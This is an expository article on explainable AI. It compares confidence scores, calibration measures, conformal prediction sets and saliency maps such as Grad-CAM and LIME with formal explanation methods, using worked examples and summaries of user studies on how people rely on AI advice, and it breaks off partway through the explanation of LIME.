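# How well saliency maps and confidence scores convey AI model behaviour to users, compared with formal explanation methods

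## Confidence scores, saliency maps and formal explanations defined

Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) is the branch of machine-learning research that tries to make the behaviour of trained models understandable to people. Most users encounter XAI through a *display*, which is whatever an interface shows about a model's output. A display includes the result and may add a score, a coloured overlay, a few similar cases or some text. Researchers disagree about whether such displays help non-specialists understand why a model behaves as it does, and some argue that the field should start from explanations with an explicit mathematical definition.

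Suppose someone gives a photograph of a coastline to an image classifier, a model that sorts pictures into fixed categories. The screen shows the word "lighthouse", "94%", and the photograph with a red glow over the tower. The label is the category the model chose. The percentage is a confidence score, which shows how sure the model is of that choice. The glow is a saliency map, which marks the pixels that counted most towards it. Nothing on the screen explains why those pixels led to that category. *How Explainable AI Affects Human Performance* (Müller, 2024), a review of 68 user studies, makes this point about the overlay: users can see where the model is "attending" and still have no idea what it does with the information there.

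### Confidence and calibration

A *confidence score* is a system's estimate, given as a number or label, of how likely its own answer is to be correct. In an image classifier, it is normally the largest number produced by the last step of the computation, which converts the raw scores for each category into numbers that add up to 1. Companies often withhold the internal probabilities of chat assistants, so researchers ask the model to write down a number instead.

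Such a number is worth something only if it matches the system's record. That match is *calibration*. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, give the standard illustration: of 100 predictions made with a confidence of 0.8, about 80 should be right. If $\hat{Y}$ is the model's answer, $Y$ the correct one and $\hat{P}$ the confidence, perfect calibration means

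$$P(\hat{Y} = Y \mid \hat{P} = p) = p \quad \text{for every } p \text{ between 0 and 1.}$$

Nobody can check this for every value of $p$ with a finite number of answers. The usual way round the problem is *expected calibration error*, or ECE. One sorts the answers into groups (bins) of similar confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and actual accuracy in each group, and averages the gaps, giving larger groups more weight:

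$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

Here $B_m$ is a group and $n$ is the total number of answers. If a system gives 100 answers a confidence of 90% and 72 of them are right, the gap is 18 points, and with no other answers the ECE is 0.18. If the same system gives another 300 answers a confidence of 60% and 186 (62%) are right, the gap for that group is only 2 points, and the ECE, a weighted average of the gaps, falls to 0.06. The answers marked 90% are no more reliable than before, and they are probably the ones a user is most likely to accept. For high-risk uses, Guo and colleagues therefore also give the largest single gap, which stays at 18 points in this example.

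Gaps of this size occur in practice. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026), an audit of AI question-answering, found that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol stated a confidence of about 98 but was right about 82% of the time, while Anthropic's Fable 5 was close to calibrated when the evidence was not buried. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) found a far larger gap on open conjectures in geometry. ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra gave itself an average 0.617 chance of settling each conjecture and settled about a tenth of them, for an ECE of 0.513. The model had picked only problems it thought it had at least an even chance of settling. This selection favours problems whose difficulty it underestimated, so its ECE would probably be lower on an ordinary list.

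Classifiers can also be underconfident. Guo and colleagues found the image classifiers of 2017 overconfident, but *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues, 2021) ranked the newest ones among the best calibrated. *Beyond Overconfidence* (Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner, 2025) then found a later generation underconfident on ImageNet, the standard collection of web photographs. Adjusting the scores with a single parameter cut the ECE of one model, ConvNeXt, from 0.094 to 0.016. On badly corrupted images, however, the same kind of adjustment left another model, EVA, worse calibrated than it was with no adjustment. A calibration figure therefore applies to a particular model on a particular kind of input, and users can't assume it holds for different inputs.

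ECE depends on where one draws the boundaries between groups, and it can be perfect even when the scores don't help users tell right answers from wrong ones. A system that is right 72% of the time and marks every answer 72% gets a perfect ECE of zero. Some researchers prefer the *Brier score*, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 for right, 0 for wrong), where lower is better. With 72 of 100 answers right, marking them all 90% gives 0.234, marking them all 72% gives 0.202, and marking the right ones 100% and the wrong ones 0% gives 0. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 chat models on 200 four-way multiple-choice questions. Five models scored worse than the 0.1875 one gets by guessing at random and stating 25% each time, several despite reasonable accuracy.

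### Saliency maps and the definitions behind them

The glow on the lighthouse comes from a family of methods called *feature attribution*. A feature is one item of the input, such as a patient's age or a pixel's brightness, and an attribution method gives each feature a number for its contribution to one output. For an image, these numbers form a grid, and a *saliency map* shows that grid as highlighted regions. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) presented an early version that ranked pixels by their influence on the score for a category. Dozens of other methods have followed, and they typically produce different maps for the same image.

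There are also several ways to draw a saliency map, such as showing only the pixels above a cut-off, tracing contour lines, or colouring every pixel on a continuous scale. In *Graphical Perception of Saliency-based Model Explanations*, Zhao, Li and Berger (2023) asked people whether a saliency map lined up with the object in a photograph, and found that their judgements varied with how the map was drawn. People were also more forgiving of maps that spilled over the object's edges than of maps that covered too little of it.

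The contrast between displays and formal methods is partly one between a picture and the definition behind it. Even the most mathematically rigorous attribution method gives users a heat map if its scores are drawn as colours over a photograph. A logical explanation can also become a picture if every pixel it leaves out is blacked out. An experiment that compares "heat maps" with "formal explanations" may therefore change both the quantity computed and the way it is shown.

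Some displays don't use attribution. An interface can show *similar cases*, which are past inputs that resemble the current one, and their outcomes. A language model can write a justification of its answer, and many models also produce *reasoning text*, the step-by-step text that comes before the answer. Both read like explanations, whether or not they match the model's computation. *Faithfulness* is the degree to which an explanation reports what the model actually computed. Researchers have several tests for faithfulness, and Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026) point out in *Position* that a method can pass one and fail another because the tests check different things.

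### Formal explanations, broadly and strictly

A *formal explanation method*, in the broad sense, is one with an explicit mathematical definition of what counts as an explanation. A simplified loan model illustrates the main types. It approves a loan if the applicant has a high income and either no debts or a guarantor. It refuses an applicant with a high income, some debts and no guarantor.

A *counterfactual explanation* is a small change to the input that would have changed the output. The two here are clearing the debts and finding a guarantor.

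*Shapley values*, which come from the game theory of the 1950s, divide the outcome among the features. Start from the approval rate over all possible applicants, counting each combination of the three facts as equally common; that rate is 3/8. Then fix this applicant's actual facts one after another, note how far each step moves the approval rate, and average the movements over every possible order of steps. For a set of features $F$, with $v(S)$ the approval rate once the facts in $S$ are fixed, feature $i$ receives

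$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq F \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(|F|-|S|-1)!}{|F|!}\,\bigl(v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr)$$

The high income gets +5/24, the debts −7/24 and the missing guarantor −7/24. The three values add up to −3/8, which is the change from the average approval rate to 0, where refusal is certain.

A *sufficient reason*, also called an abductive explanation, is a minimal set of feature values that fixes the output whatever the other features are. For this applicant it consists of the debts and the missing guarantor, since with those two facts in place the model refuses at any income. If $x$ is the applicant's input and $f$ the model, a set $S$ is sufficient when

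$$f(x_S; z_{\bar{S}}) = f(x) \quad \text{for every possible input } z,$$

where the features in $S$ keep the applicant's values and all the others take theirs from $z$. "Minimal" means that one can't drop any feature from the set without losing the guarantee. The mirror image is a *contrastive reason*, a set of features that can flip the output if one changes them and leaves the rest alone. Bassan, Huang and Katz (2026), in *Unifying Formal Explanations*, note that this coincides with a counterfactual when one measures the size of a change by the number of features it touches.

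Income has a sizeable Shapley value but is not part of the sufficient reason. Both results are correct. Shapley values describe average changes in the model's output across many hypothetical applicants, while a sufficient reason is a set of feature values that is enough to determine the decision in this case. A user who doesn't know which explanation is on the screen could easily draw the wrong conclusion about income.

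Some authors reserve the word "formal" for *logic-based explanations*, whose claims are proved to hold for every input in a stated range. *Logic-Based Explainability* (Marques-Silva, 2024) includes sufficient and contrastive reasons that meet this standard. It classes three of the best-known tools in the field as non-rigorous: LIME, which fits a simple linear model around one input; SHAP, the usual software for Shapley values; and Anchors, which looks for sufficient sets by sampling. The output of Anchors looks like a sufficient reason, but when *Explaining, Fast and Slow* (2025) checked the sets that Anchors and a similar sampling method had found for neural networks, at most a quarter were sufficient.

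Because the strict guarantee must hold for every conceivable input, the set of features can grow so large that it is not very informative. A softer version requires the output to stay the same with at least a chosen probability, such as 95%, when the features outside the set vary at random. Setting the probability to 100% restores the strict guarantee.

Much XAI research does not meet even the broad definition. Moshkovitz and colleagues used a language model to review 617 explainability papers from three leading machine-learning conferences and found a formal definition of the aim in only 11%. The figure is approximate, since the model agreed with human readers on 88% of a small sample of questions. They identify counterfactuals as a type of explanation with a clear target and feature attribution as one without an agreed definition. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (Haufe, Wilming and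 colleagues, 2024) makes the same criticism of LIME, whose inventors never specified which features it *ought* to highlight, so there is no standard for judging its output. The paper also argues that axioms are not enough. An axiom may require, for instance, that a feature the model ignores gets a score of zero. This is a sensible check, but a method can pass it and still be useless for the purpose at hand. By that standard, the Shapley formula defines a number exactly but does not establish that it is the number a user needs.

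### What the experiments measure

The most direct test of understanding is *forward simulation*, in which people predict what the model will output on a new input. Someone who understands a model's rules should be able to apply them to cases they haven't seen. Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, ran the test in four steps. Participants studied 16 examples with the model's predictions, predicted its output on 16 or 32 new inputs, studied the original examples again with explanations added, and then predicted its output on the same new inputs again. Hase and Bansal credited any improvement to the explanations.

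Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, object that people who always see the explanations second may improve through practice alone. They assign different participants to each condition and divide the accuracy of those who trained with explanations by the accuracy of those who trained without. If the first group predicts the model correctly 80% of the time and the second 64%, the ratio is 1.25. They remove the explanations during the test, because an explanation that reveals the prediction would otherwise get a perfect score, and they give a third group a fake saliency map that carries no information about the model. When a classifier is nearly always right, participants can predict its output by naming what is in the picture, without having learned anything about the classifier, so a good test includes enough of the model's errors to make that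 strategy fail.

In *counterfactual simulation*, people see an input and the model's output, then predict the model's output for an altered version of the input. *Rules or Weights?* (2026) uses the name for a slightly different task, in which participants find a change that flips the output. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) applies the prediction task to explanations of language models.

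Other experiments examine the user's own decisions rather than the model's behaviour. *Decision accuracy* is the share of the user's final answers that are right, and it means little without a comparison. People who get an AI's advice and an explanation may do better than people working alone simply because the AI is accurate, so isolating the explanation's effect requires a group that gets only the advice.

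Accuracy can also hide the most important failure, *over-reliance*, which means accepting the system's answer when it is wrong. A user who accepts every answer from a system that is right in 90 cases out of 100 scores 90%, perhaps better than they would have managed alone, but also accepts all ten errors. Rejecting the system's answer when it is right is *under-reliance*. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), a review of 22 experiments, describes a problem with simply counting these cases. Someone who mistakes a lighthouse for a chimney, sees that the system also says "chimney" and keeps their answer is counted as over-reliant, even though the advice changed nothing. Most of the experiments therefore record an answer both before and after the advice, which allows two finer measures. Relative AI reliance is how often people who started out wrong switch to correct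 advice, and relative self-reliance is how often people who started out right keep their answer despite wrong advice.

*Trust* is an attitude. Researchers measure it with questionnaires, as they do how well people feel they understand a system and how useful they find an explanation. Questionnaires are cheap to run, and nearly all of the 22 experiments included them, but the answers can't replace behavioural measures. Someone's trust in a system as a whole doesn't show whether they can tell its right answers from its wrong ones case by case, which is what good reliance requires. A person can trust a system highly because it tends to agree with them, or distrust it and have to use it anyway.

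People's ratings of an explanation don't always match how well they perform with it. Müller reports that saliency maps often raised people's stated trust without improving their joint performance with the AI. Müller also cites *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI* (Buçinca, Lin and colleagues, 2020), which found that people can perform worse with the explanation method they like better of two. Specialists seem to have a similar problem. Of the 34 researchers and practitioners whom Moshkovitz and colleagues surveyed, about three quarters called explanation methods moderately or significantly helpful in their own projects, and 44% said they had run into the problem of not knowing how to check an explanation's quality.

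## The view that users mainly need a reliable confidence score

Someone who uses an AI system has to decide, case by case, whether to accept its answer. That decision depends on how likely the answer is to be right, which a calibrated confidence score estimates. A saliency map is a much less direct guide. To use one, a person has to know which pixels a good classifier would rely on, judge whether the map highlights those pixels, and then guess how far a mismatch raises the risk of error. A score makes these steps unnecessary. Most classifiers already compute one, and anyone with a record of past answers can check it. People plan their day around a 90% chance of rain without knowing how the forecasting model works, and on this view the users of other models are in much the same position.

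### What a score can add in 100 cases

Suppose a person working alone gets 70 of 100 cases right and a model gets 80. The model's confidence is 95% on 60 of the cases and 57.5% on the other 40. These scores are calibrated, so the model is right on 57 of the 60 and 23 of the 40. Without the scores, the person can't tell the two groups apart and does best by accepting every answer, which gives 80. With the scores, they can accept the model's answers on the 60 and use their own on the 40. If they get 70% of those 40 right, that adds 28 to the model's 57, and the total is 85, more than either gets alone.

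However, cases that are hard for a model are often hard for people too. Suppose the person is right on 80% of the 60 easier cases and 55% of the 40 harder ones, which is still 70 overall. They now get 22 of the harder cases right, for a total of 79. That is one fewer than if they had accepted everything, even though they followed a perfectly calibrated score in a sensible way.

More generally, let $c_i$ be the model's calibrated confidence on case $i$ and $h_i$ the person's own chance of being right. If the person overrules the model on a set of cases $T$, the expected number of right answers changes by

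$$\sum_{i \in T} (h_i - c_i)$$

In the example, this is 40 × (0.70 − 0.575) = +5 or 40 × (0.55 − 0.575) = −1. The display shows only $c_i$, so the person has to supply $h_i$, their own accuracy on the kind of case the model finds hard, and most people have no record of that.

### Experiments with scores

Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020), in *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*, ran the founding experiment on this question. They asked 72 people, recruited online, to guess whether individuals in the 1994 US census earned more than $50,000 a year. Participants saw eight facts about each individual, such as age, occupation and marital status, along with how often people who shared each fact earned that much. After 20 practice cases, they judged 40 more. In each, they made their own guess, saw information from a model, and then chose between their guess and the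 model's. For half the participants, this information included a confidence score, stated as how many times out of 10 the model is right about similar people.

Participants who saw no confidence scores switched to the model's answer about equally often whether its confidence was high or low. Those who saw scores switched considerably more often when confidence was above 80%, and seemed to switch a little less often when it was below 60%. Zhang and colleagues call this an improvement in trust calibration, meaning that people relied on the model more when it was more likely to be right. The pattern held even for participants who had to hand over the decision without seeing the model's answer.

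Joint accuracy did not improve. The participants were right 65% of the time on their own and the model 75%, and the model was more accurate at every level of confidence, including the lowest. When a low score led people to rely on their own judgement, that judgement was therefore no better than the model's, as in the version of the example that ends at 79. At high confidence, people and model seldom disagreed, so a greater willingness to switch changed few answers. Zhang and colleagues had tried to give some participants an advantage by training a second model without marital status, the most informative fact, and telling those participants that the model lacked it. But this model was almost as accurate as the full one (83% against 84% on ordinary test cases), so the advantage was probably slight.

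Their second study replaced the score with an explanation. Nine people saw a bar chart of Shapley values, which showed how far each fact pushed the model towards predicting a high or low income. They switched to the model's answer about equally often whatever the model's confidence, much like people who had seen no extra information, and their final accuracy was no better than that group's. A modest benefit could easily have gone unnoticed among so few people, but the effect of the scores was visible in a group of the same size.

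The failure is a little surprising, because the chart indirectly showed the model's confidence. If the bars pointing each way nearly cancel out, the model has low confidence in its prediction. Zhang and colleagues suspect that people without training in machine learning don't add up the bars and instead check whether the longest one makes sense. The longest bar was often marital status, which looks like a sensible reason to predict a high income whether or not the model is confident.

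A more recent comparison also supports this view. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) tested predicted probabilities, heat maps and explanations written by a language model as aids to solving visual puzzles. When the model was wrong, people who saw probabilities still answered correctly 37.5% of the time, compared with 16.2% for those who read explanations. But when the model was right, they agreed with it less often, 75.8% of the time compared with 84.2%. If these rates hold, probabilities lead to more right answers than explanations only when the model is wrong in more than about 28% of cases. None of the aids clearly improved accuracy over the prediction alone, but participants rated the probabilities most favourably.

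So scores seem to make people more selective, and more so than explanations do. Whether this improves their decisions depends on how often the model is wrong and what information they have that the model lacks.

### When the score is wrong

The scores in the census experiment were well calibrated. *Too Sure for Our Own Good* (Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues, AAAI 2026) compared calibrated and miscalibrated confidence labels. The 184 participants were given 20 logic puzzles, each with five possible answers. After answering a puzzle, they saw advice labelled high, medium or low confidence and could then change their answer. The advice came from a script and was right on exactly ten puzzles. Between the first and final answers, accuracy rose by 20 percentage points when the labels were calibrated and by 2 points when they were miscalibrated.

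"Calibrated" here describes only right answers with a high confidence label and wrong answers with a low one, which is stricter than the ordinary meaning. In ordinary usage, a system that marks 60 answers 95% and gets 57 of them right is perfectly calibrated, but by this definition the three confident errors are miscalibrated. The calibrated labels therefore showed users which answers were right, while the miscalibrated labels were misleading, since they were high on wrong answers and low on right ones. The 18-point difference is the gap between perfect labels and reversed ones, and a real system with good ordinary calibration would fall somewhere in between.

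The experiment clearly shows how closely people follow the confidence label. Fregosi and colleagues measured automation bias as the ratio of how often people abandoned a right answer for wrong advice to how often they kept their answer. A value of 1 means the two were equally common. The ratio was 0.14 when the wrong advice had a low confidence label and 0.46 when it had a high one. They measured conservatism bias as the ratio of how often people who had started out wrong rejected right advice to how often they accepted it. This ratio was 0.54 when the labels were calibrated and 6.29 when they weren't, so labels that understated how reliable the advice was led people to reject much of the good advice.

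Participants saw a mix of calibrated and miscalibrated labels. Of the 15 puzzles with a high or low label, the label fitted the advice in eight and contradicted it in seven, which is barely better than chance. Participants relied on the labels anyway. They also rated advice as more useful when its label was high (2.48 on a four-point scale, against 1.87 when it was low), while calibration made little difference to the ratings (2.21 against 2.09). Everyone saw the same puzzles in the same order, and the calibrated and miscalibrated labels were on different puzzles, so some of the difference in accuracy may come from the puzzles themselves.

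This view depends on the score being reliable, but users can't be expected to notice when it isn't, so someone else has to check it for the model and kind of input in question. The most accurate score also may not be the most helpful one. Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou (2022), cited by Fregosi and colleagues, found that making a model look more confident than it was could sometimes improve people's decisions, because people tend to misread probabilities. Fregosi and colleagues think this is too risky when the stakes are high, and their own results give some support for that view.

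Professionals may have trouble with high scores too. Rezaeian, Bayrak and Asan (2025), in *Explainability and AI Confidence in Clinical Decision Support Systems*, asked 28 clinicians, most of them radiologists, to classify breast ultrasound images as healthy, benign or malignant. The model that advised them was right 81% of the time. When it displayed a confidence of 90% or more, the clinicians were less accurate than when it gave only a suggestion, which Rezaeian and colleagues attributed to increased over-reliance. When the confidence was below 90%, the clinicians trusted the model less, agreed with it less and took longer to decide, but their accuracy didn't change significantly.

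This evidence is only suggestive. The paper's abstract reports that high scores substantially increased trust, but the detailed results show no significant rise in either trust or agreement. Over-reliance is inferred from the drop in accuracy, which was small. The clinicians also all saw the suggestions without scores before seeing them with scores, so tiredness or a harder batch of images could have caused some of the drop.

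If people use confidence scores poorly, a system could withhold its low-confidence predictions. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) tested a version of this with clinicians who diagnosed 45 hospital patients. Some worked alone, some saw all of a model's predictions, and some saw the predictions with the potentially harmful ones withheld. Withholding them reduced the harm from over-reliance overall, but the clinicians then missed more conditions that were present.

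### Prediction sets

A single answer with a score of 57.5% leaves the user with an obvious question, namely what else it might be. A *prediction set* is a list of candidate labels that contains the right one with at least a chosen probability. If $C(X)$ is the set for input $X$, $Y$ the right label and $\alpha$ the error rate one is willing to accept, the guarantee is

$$P\bigl(Y \in C(X)\bigr) \ge 1 - \alpha$$

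The probability on the left is the set's *coverage*. The standard way to achieve it is *conformal prediction*, which works with any trained classifier. For a target of 90%, the method uses, say, 99 cases with known answers that played no part in training. Each case's score is 1 minus the probability that the model gave to the right label, so a large score means the model was far off. The threshold is the 90th smallest of the 99 scores or, with $n$ cases, the score in position $\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$ from the smallest. For a new input, the set contains every label for which 1 minus the model's probability is below the threshold.

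If the threshold is 0.85, for example, the set includes every label with a probability above 15%. If the model scores a photograph as 60% lighthouse, 25% chimney and 10% water tower, the set is {lighthouse, chimney}. If it scores a photograph as 94% lighthouse, the set is {lighthouse}. The size of the set is a rough signal of the model's confidence.

Conformal prediction's guarantee holds even if the model's probabilities are badly calibrated. In *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a comparison of models that screen for eye disease, some prediction sets built from the raw probabilities contained the right label less than 1% of the time. Conformal prediction brought that rate close to the target.

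But the guarantee holds only on average. If 80 of 100 patients are straightforward and 20 are unusual, sets that cover 95% of the first group and only 70% of the second still have a coverage of exactly 90%. The guarantee also requires new cases to come from the same mix as the calibration cases. The average is taken over all the calibration samples one might have drawn, so coverage based on one small sample can fall well below the target. With nine calibration cases and a 90% target, the threshold is the largest of the nine values, and the chance that it covers less than 80% of future cases is $0.8^9$, or about 13%. *A Critical Perspective on Finite Sample Conformal Prediction Theory in Medical Applications* (2025) warns that inexperienced clinicians may rely on samples that are too small because the standard guarantee holds for any sample size.

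*Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making* (Cresswell, Sui and colleagues, 2024) reports a preregistered trial with 450 people. Each participant did one of three tasks: naming an object in a photograph shown for 0.22 seconds, naming the emotion in a Reddit comment, or classifying a name in a sentence. They worked without help, with the model's top three labels, or with a conformal set that had the same coverage as the top three. People were most accurate with conformal sets on all three tasks. On the Reddit comments, they got 59.1% right with conformal sets and 55.4% with the top three labels.

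Most of the benefit came from cases where the set had shrunk to a single label. The result is therefore weaker evidence for sets than it seems, because a set with one label is just a confident answer. Nobody in the trial saw the model's top answer with a score, so the trial can't show that sets are better than scores. On two of the three tasks, the model's top answer was more accurate than people were with any of the displays (67.2% on the Reddit comments). Sets also tended to make people worse at recognising the objects that the model recognised poorly, such as bandages and batteries. *Conformal Prediction Sets Can Cause Disparate Impact* (2024), which used a similar experimental design, found that sets can have unequal effects on different groups.

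Zhang, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Utility of Conformal Prediction Sets for AI-Advised Image Labeling*, did include scores. They had 599 people label photographs, with 1,000 labels to choose from, and gave them no AI help, the top label with its score, the top ten labels with their scores, or a prediction set. Overall accuracy with the three AI displays was almost the same, at 63%, 64% and 66%, compared with 41% for people on their own. The differences appeared when the photographs were blurred or covered in artificial snow and frost, which the model had not met before. On the easy ones among these, people did best with the top label and its score (about 90%) and worst with sets (about 80%). On the hard ones the order changed:

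| Hard, degraded photographs | No AI | Top label with score | Top ten with scores | Prediction set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shorter sets (about 30 labels) | 24% | 17% | 36% | 45% |
| Longer sets (about 91 labels) | 52% | 41% | 30% | 51% |

The model's top label was nearly always wrong on these photographs, and people who saw it with its confidence score did worse than people with no help. The sets of labels still contained the right one about 90% of the time because they grew longer, although the formal guarantee no longer applied to such images. But people shown sets of 91 labels did no better than people with no help. On hard photographs that were not degraded, people's accuracy fell as the sets got longer. A set seems to be most useful when it is short, but a short set adds little beyond a good score.

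In *Probing, Fusion, and Trustworthiness* (2026), a study of cancer classifiers, the label set contained the right label in 79.7% of the cases where the model's top label was wrong. For one breast cancer patient, the labels in the set differed mainly on HER2, a protein that affects the choice of treatment, so a clinician could see which laboratory test to order next. A single confidence score, such as 60%, would not have shown which test to order. However, *Validation of conformal prediction in cervical atypia classification* compared sets with the labels that several experts had given the same cells, and found that the sets often included unlikely labels. Neither result shows what clinicians would do with the sets.

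A stricter design forces people to choose from the shortlist. *Narrowing Action Choices with AI Improves Human Sequential Decisions* (Straitouri, Tsirtsis and colleagues, 2025) tested this design with 1,600 people who played a game about containing wildfires. At each step, an AI player narrowed down the available moves and the human picked one of those left. People with this support did about 30% better than people playing alone and over 2% better than the AI alone, and it is rare for a combination to beat both. The design works without explaining why the AI ruled out a move, which fits the view that users can do well without an explanation.

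However, restricting people to a single option leaves the decision to the AI. *Give Me a Choice* (2024) found that people with only one option left made faster and better decisions than people with two, four or six, but felt less autonomous. They also found the task less meaningful than people with two or six options did.

Hullman, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making*, conclude that the value of prediction sets for human decisions "remains elusive", because it is unclear how coverage relates to what people are trying to achieve. For example, if a set includes every diagnosis with a probability of at least 15%, the set {benign, malignant} looks the same whether the chance of malignancy is 20% or 80%. A surgeon deciding whether to operate would want to know which it is, and a calibrated probability would show this.

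### Knowing when to rely on a model without knowing why

The main objection to this view is that people can use a score to decide when to rely on a model, but not to find out why it gave its answer. Imagine two classifiers that both label a photograph "lighthouse" with a well-calibrated 94%. One responds to the tower and the other to the rocky coastline behind it. Nobody could tell them apart by their scores on ordinary photographs, but the second will fail on pictures of lighthouses on inland lakes, quite possibly with high confidence. Similarly, an applicant rejected by a loan model with 97% confidence can't learn from the score whether to clear debts or find a guarantor.

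The lack of a reason weakens the score even where it is most useful. In the 100-case example, the person improves on the model only by having information about the hard cases that the model lacks. A doctor who knows that a patient recently had an operation might want to overrule a model that is 80% sure of an infection. But if the model has already taken the operation into account, overruling it counts the same fact twice, and the doctor can't tell from the score whether it has.

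One reply is that the score itself can be explained. Le, Miller and colleagues (2022), in *Improving Model Understanding and Trust with Counterfactual Explanations of Model Confidence*, apply counterfactuals to the confidence instead of the answer. Their method looks for a small change to the input that moves the confidence past a chosen level while the predicted answer stays the same. If $x$ is the input, $U$ the confidence and $T$ the chosen level, the final version of the method searches for the altered input $x'$ that minimises

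$$\lVert x - x' \rVert + |U(x') - T|$$

where the first term is a weighted measure of how much the input has changed. In one of their examples, a model predicts with 91.5% confidence that a divorced or widowed person earns less than $50,000. If that person were married, the prediction would be the same but the confidence would drop to 43.6%. A user can see from this how heavily the model's certainty depends on marital status.

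Confidence here is the difference between the probabilities of the two possible answers, so $U = |2P - 1|$, where $P$ is the probability of either one. A confidence of 91.5% therefore corresponds to a probability of about 96% for the more likely answer, and 43.6% to about 72%. A user who mistook 43.6% for the chance of being right would think the model was doing worse than a coin toss.

In the final version, *Explaining Model Confidence Using Counterfactuals* (2023), Le and colleagues tested the idea on 180 people. Half worked with the income model and half with a model that predicts whether employees will leave their company. Participants saw three people for whom the model made the same prediction and had to pick the one it was most confident about. They gained one point for a right answer, lost two for a wrong one, and scored zero for "not enough information". Some participants saw counterfactuals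 in a table, some saw a graph of how confidence changed with one feature, and a control group saw only the inputs and the prediction. Participants given either form of explanation scored clearly higher than the control group for both models, and trusted the model more.

The test rather favoured the explanations. Participants who received them could consult them while answering, whereas the control group had no information about confidence. In many questions the three people differed in one category, such as occupation, and the explanation listed the confidence for each occupation, so a participant could look up the answer. About 90% or more of the correct answers to such questions came from participants who reasoned from the listed examples without mentioning any general pattern.

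People sometimes made mistakes when a question required them to use a general pattern. One explanation implied that the model became more certain an employee would leave as pay went down. When asked about employees with daily rates of 200, 201 and 247, one participant chose 247 because it was closest to the 400 in the example. Others assumed that confidence rose steadily with job level because the levels were numbered, or declined to answer when a value was outside the graph's range.

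Le and colleagues left it to future work to test whether people made better decisions with the explanations. The rise in trust doesn't show that their decisions improved, since the experiment didn't distinguish trust in right predictions from trust in wrong ones. The reply also loses some of the original view's appeal. A score is a single number that people can use without knowing anything about the model, but a counterfactual about a score is another explanation they have to interpret.

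## The view that users should see which inputs mattered

With a saliency map, users could tell apart the two lighthouse classifiers that share a score of 94%. If the map highlights the tower, the model is probably responding to the lighthouse. If it highlights the rocks, the model is right for the wrong reason, and anyone who knows what a lighthouse looks like can spot the problem. On this view, a display only has to show which parts of the input influenced the model, because users already know which parts should matter.

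Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, argue for this view with the example of a doctor whose model predicts that a patient has flu. The display lists sneezing and headache as evidence for flu and the absence of fatigue as evidence against it, so the doctor can judge whether these are good reasons. Measured accuracy can't replace this check, because the test data often share the quirks of the training data. One classifier they examined distinguished online posts about atheism from posts about Christianity with 94% accuracy. It relied partly on the word "Posting", which appeared in 22% of the training posts, and 99% of those were about atheism. Its accuracy on web pages from other sources was 57%.

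Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016) give a similar example with images in *Grad-CAM*. They trained a classifier to tell doctors from nurses, using 250 search-engine pictures of each, and it got 82% right in testing. Saliency maps highlighted faces and hairstyles. The maps showed only where in the image the evidence was, but the errors also pointed to gender, since the model had labelled several female doctors as nurses and male nurses as doctors. In the search results, 78% of the doctors were men and 93% of the nurses were women. After the researchers added female doctors and male nurses to the training pictures, the classifier got 90% right on a more balanced test.

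### How Grad-CAM and LIME work

Grad-CAM is one of the most common ways to make a saliency map. A review of diagnostic tools for cancer, *Human-centered AI as a framework guiding the development of image-based diagnostic tools*, found image-based explanations in 17 of 26 papers on explainable skin-cancer tools. Seven of them used Grad-CAM, more than any other image-based technique.

Grad-CAM applies to convolutional networks, which are image classifiers built from layers of pattern detectors. Each detector produces a *feature map*, a grid of numbers that records where in the image its pattern occurs and how strongly. Grad-CAM uses the feature maps from the last layer, where the grids are coarse (14 by 14 in the networks of the time) but the patterns are complex enough to include parts of objects.

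To explain the label "lighthouse", the method first calculates how much the raw lighthouse score $s$ would change if each number in each feature map increased slightly. These rates of change are the *gradients*. If $M_k(p)$ is the number in cell $p$ of the $k$-th feature map, averaging the gradients over all $n$ cells gives that map a single weight:

$$a_k = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{p=1}^{n}\frac{\partial s}{\partial M_k(p)}$$

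A positive weight means that more of the pattern would raise the lighthouse score. Next, the method multiplies each feature map by its weight, adds the results cell by cell, and replaces negative totals with zero, an operation called ReLU:

$$L(p) = \text{ReLU}\Bigl(\sum_k a_k M_k(p)\Bigr)$$

Finally, it stretches the grid to the size of the photograph and lays it on top in colour.

Suppose there are only two feature maps, one for towers with a weight of 0.5 and one for trees with a weight of −0.2. In a cell over the lighthouse, the maps have values of 4 and 1, so the total is 0.5 × 4 − 0.2 × 1 = 1.8, and the cell glows. In a cell over some trees, the values are 0 and 5, so the total is −1. The method sets this to 0, and the cell stays dark. The trees lowered the score for "lighthouse", but they look the same as a patch of sky that made no difference. Selvaraju and colleagues drop the negative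 values because saliency maps that keep them sometimes highlight more than the target object.

LIME, the method of Ribeiro and colleagues, treats the model as a sealed box. It divides the photograph into patches of similar neighbouring pixels, makes many copies with random patches greyed out, and runs the classifier on each copy. It then looks for a simple formula that predicts the classifier's output from which patches are visible. If $z$ is an altered copy, $z'$ a list of ones and zeros for its visible and hidden patches, and $f(z)$ the probability of "lighthouse", LIME chooses the patch weights $w$ that minimise

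$$\sum_{z}\pi_x(z)\,\bigl(f(z) - w \cdot z'\bigr)^2$$

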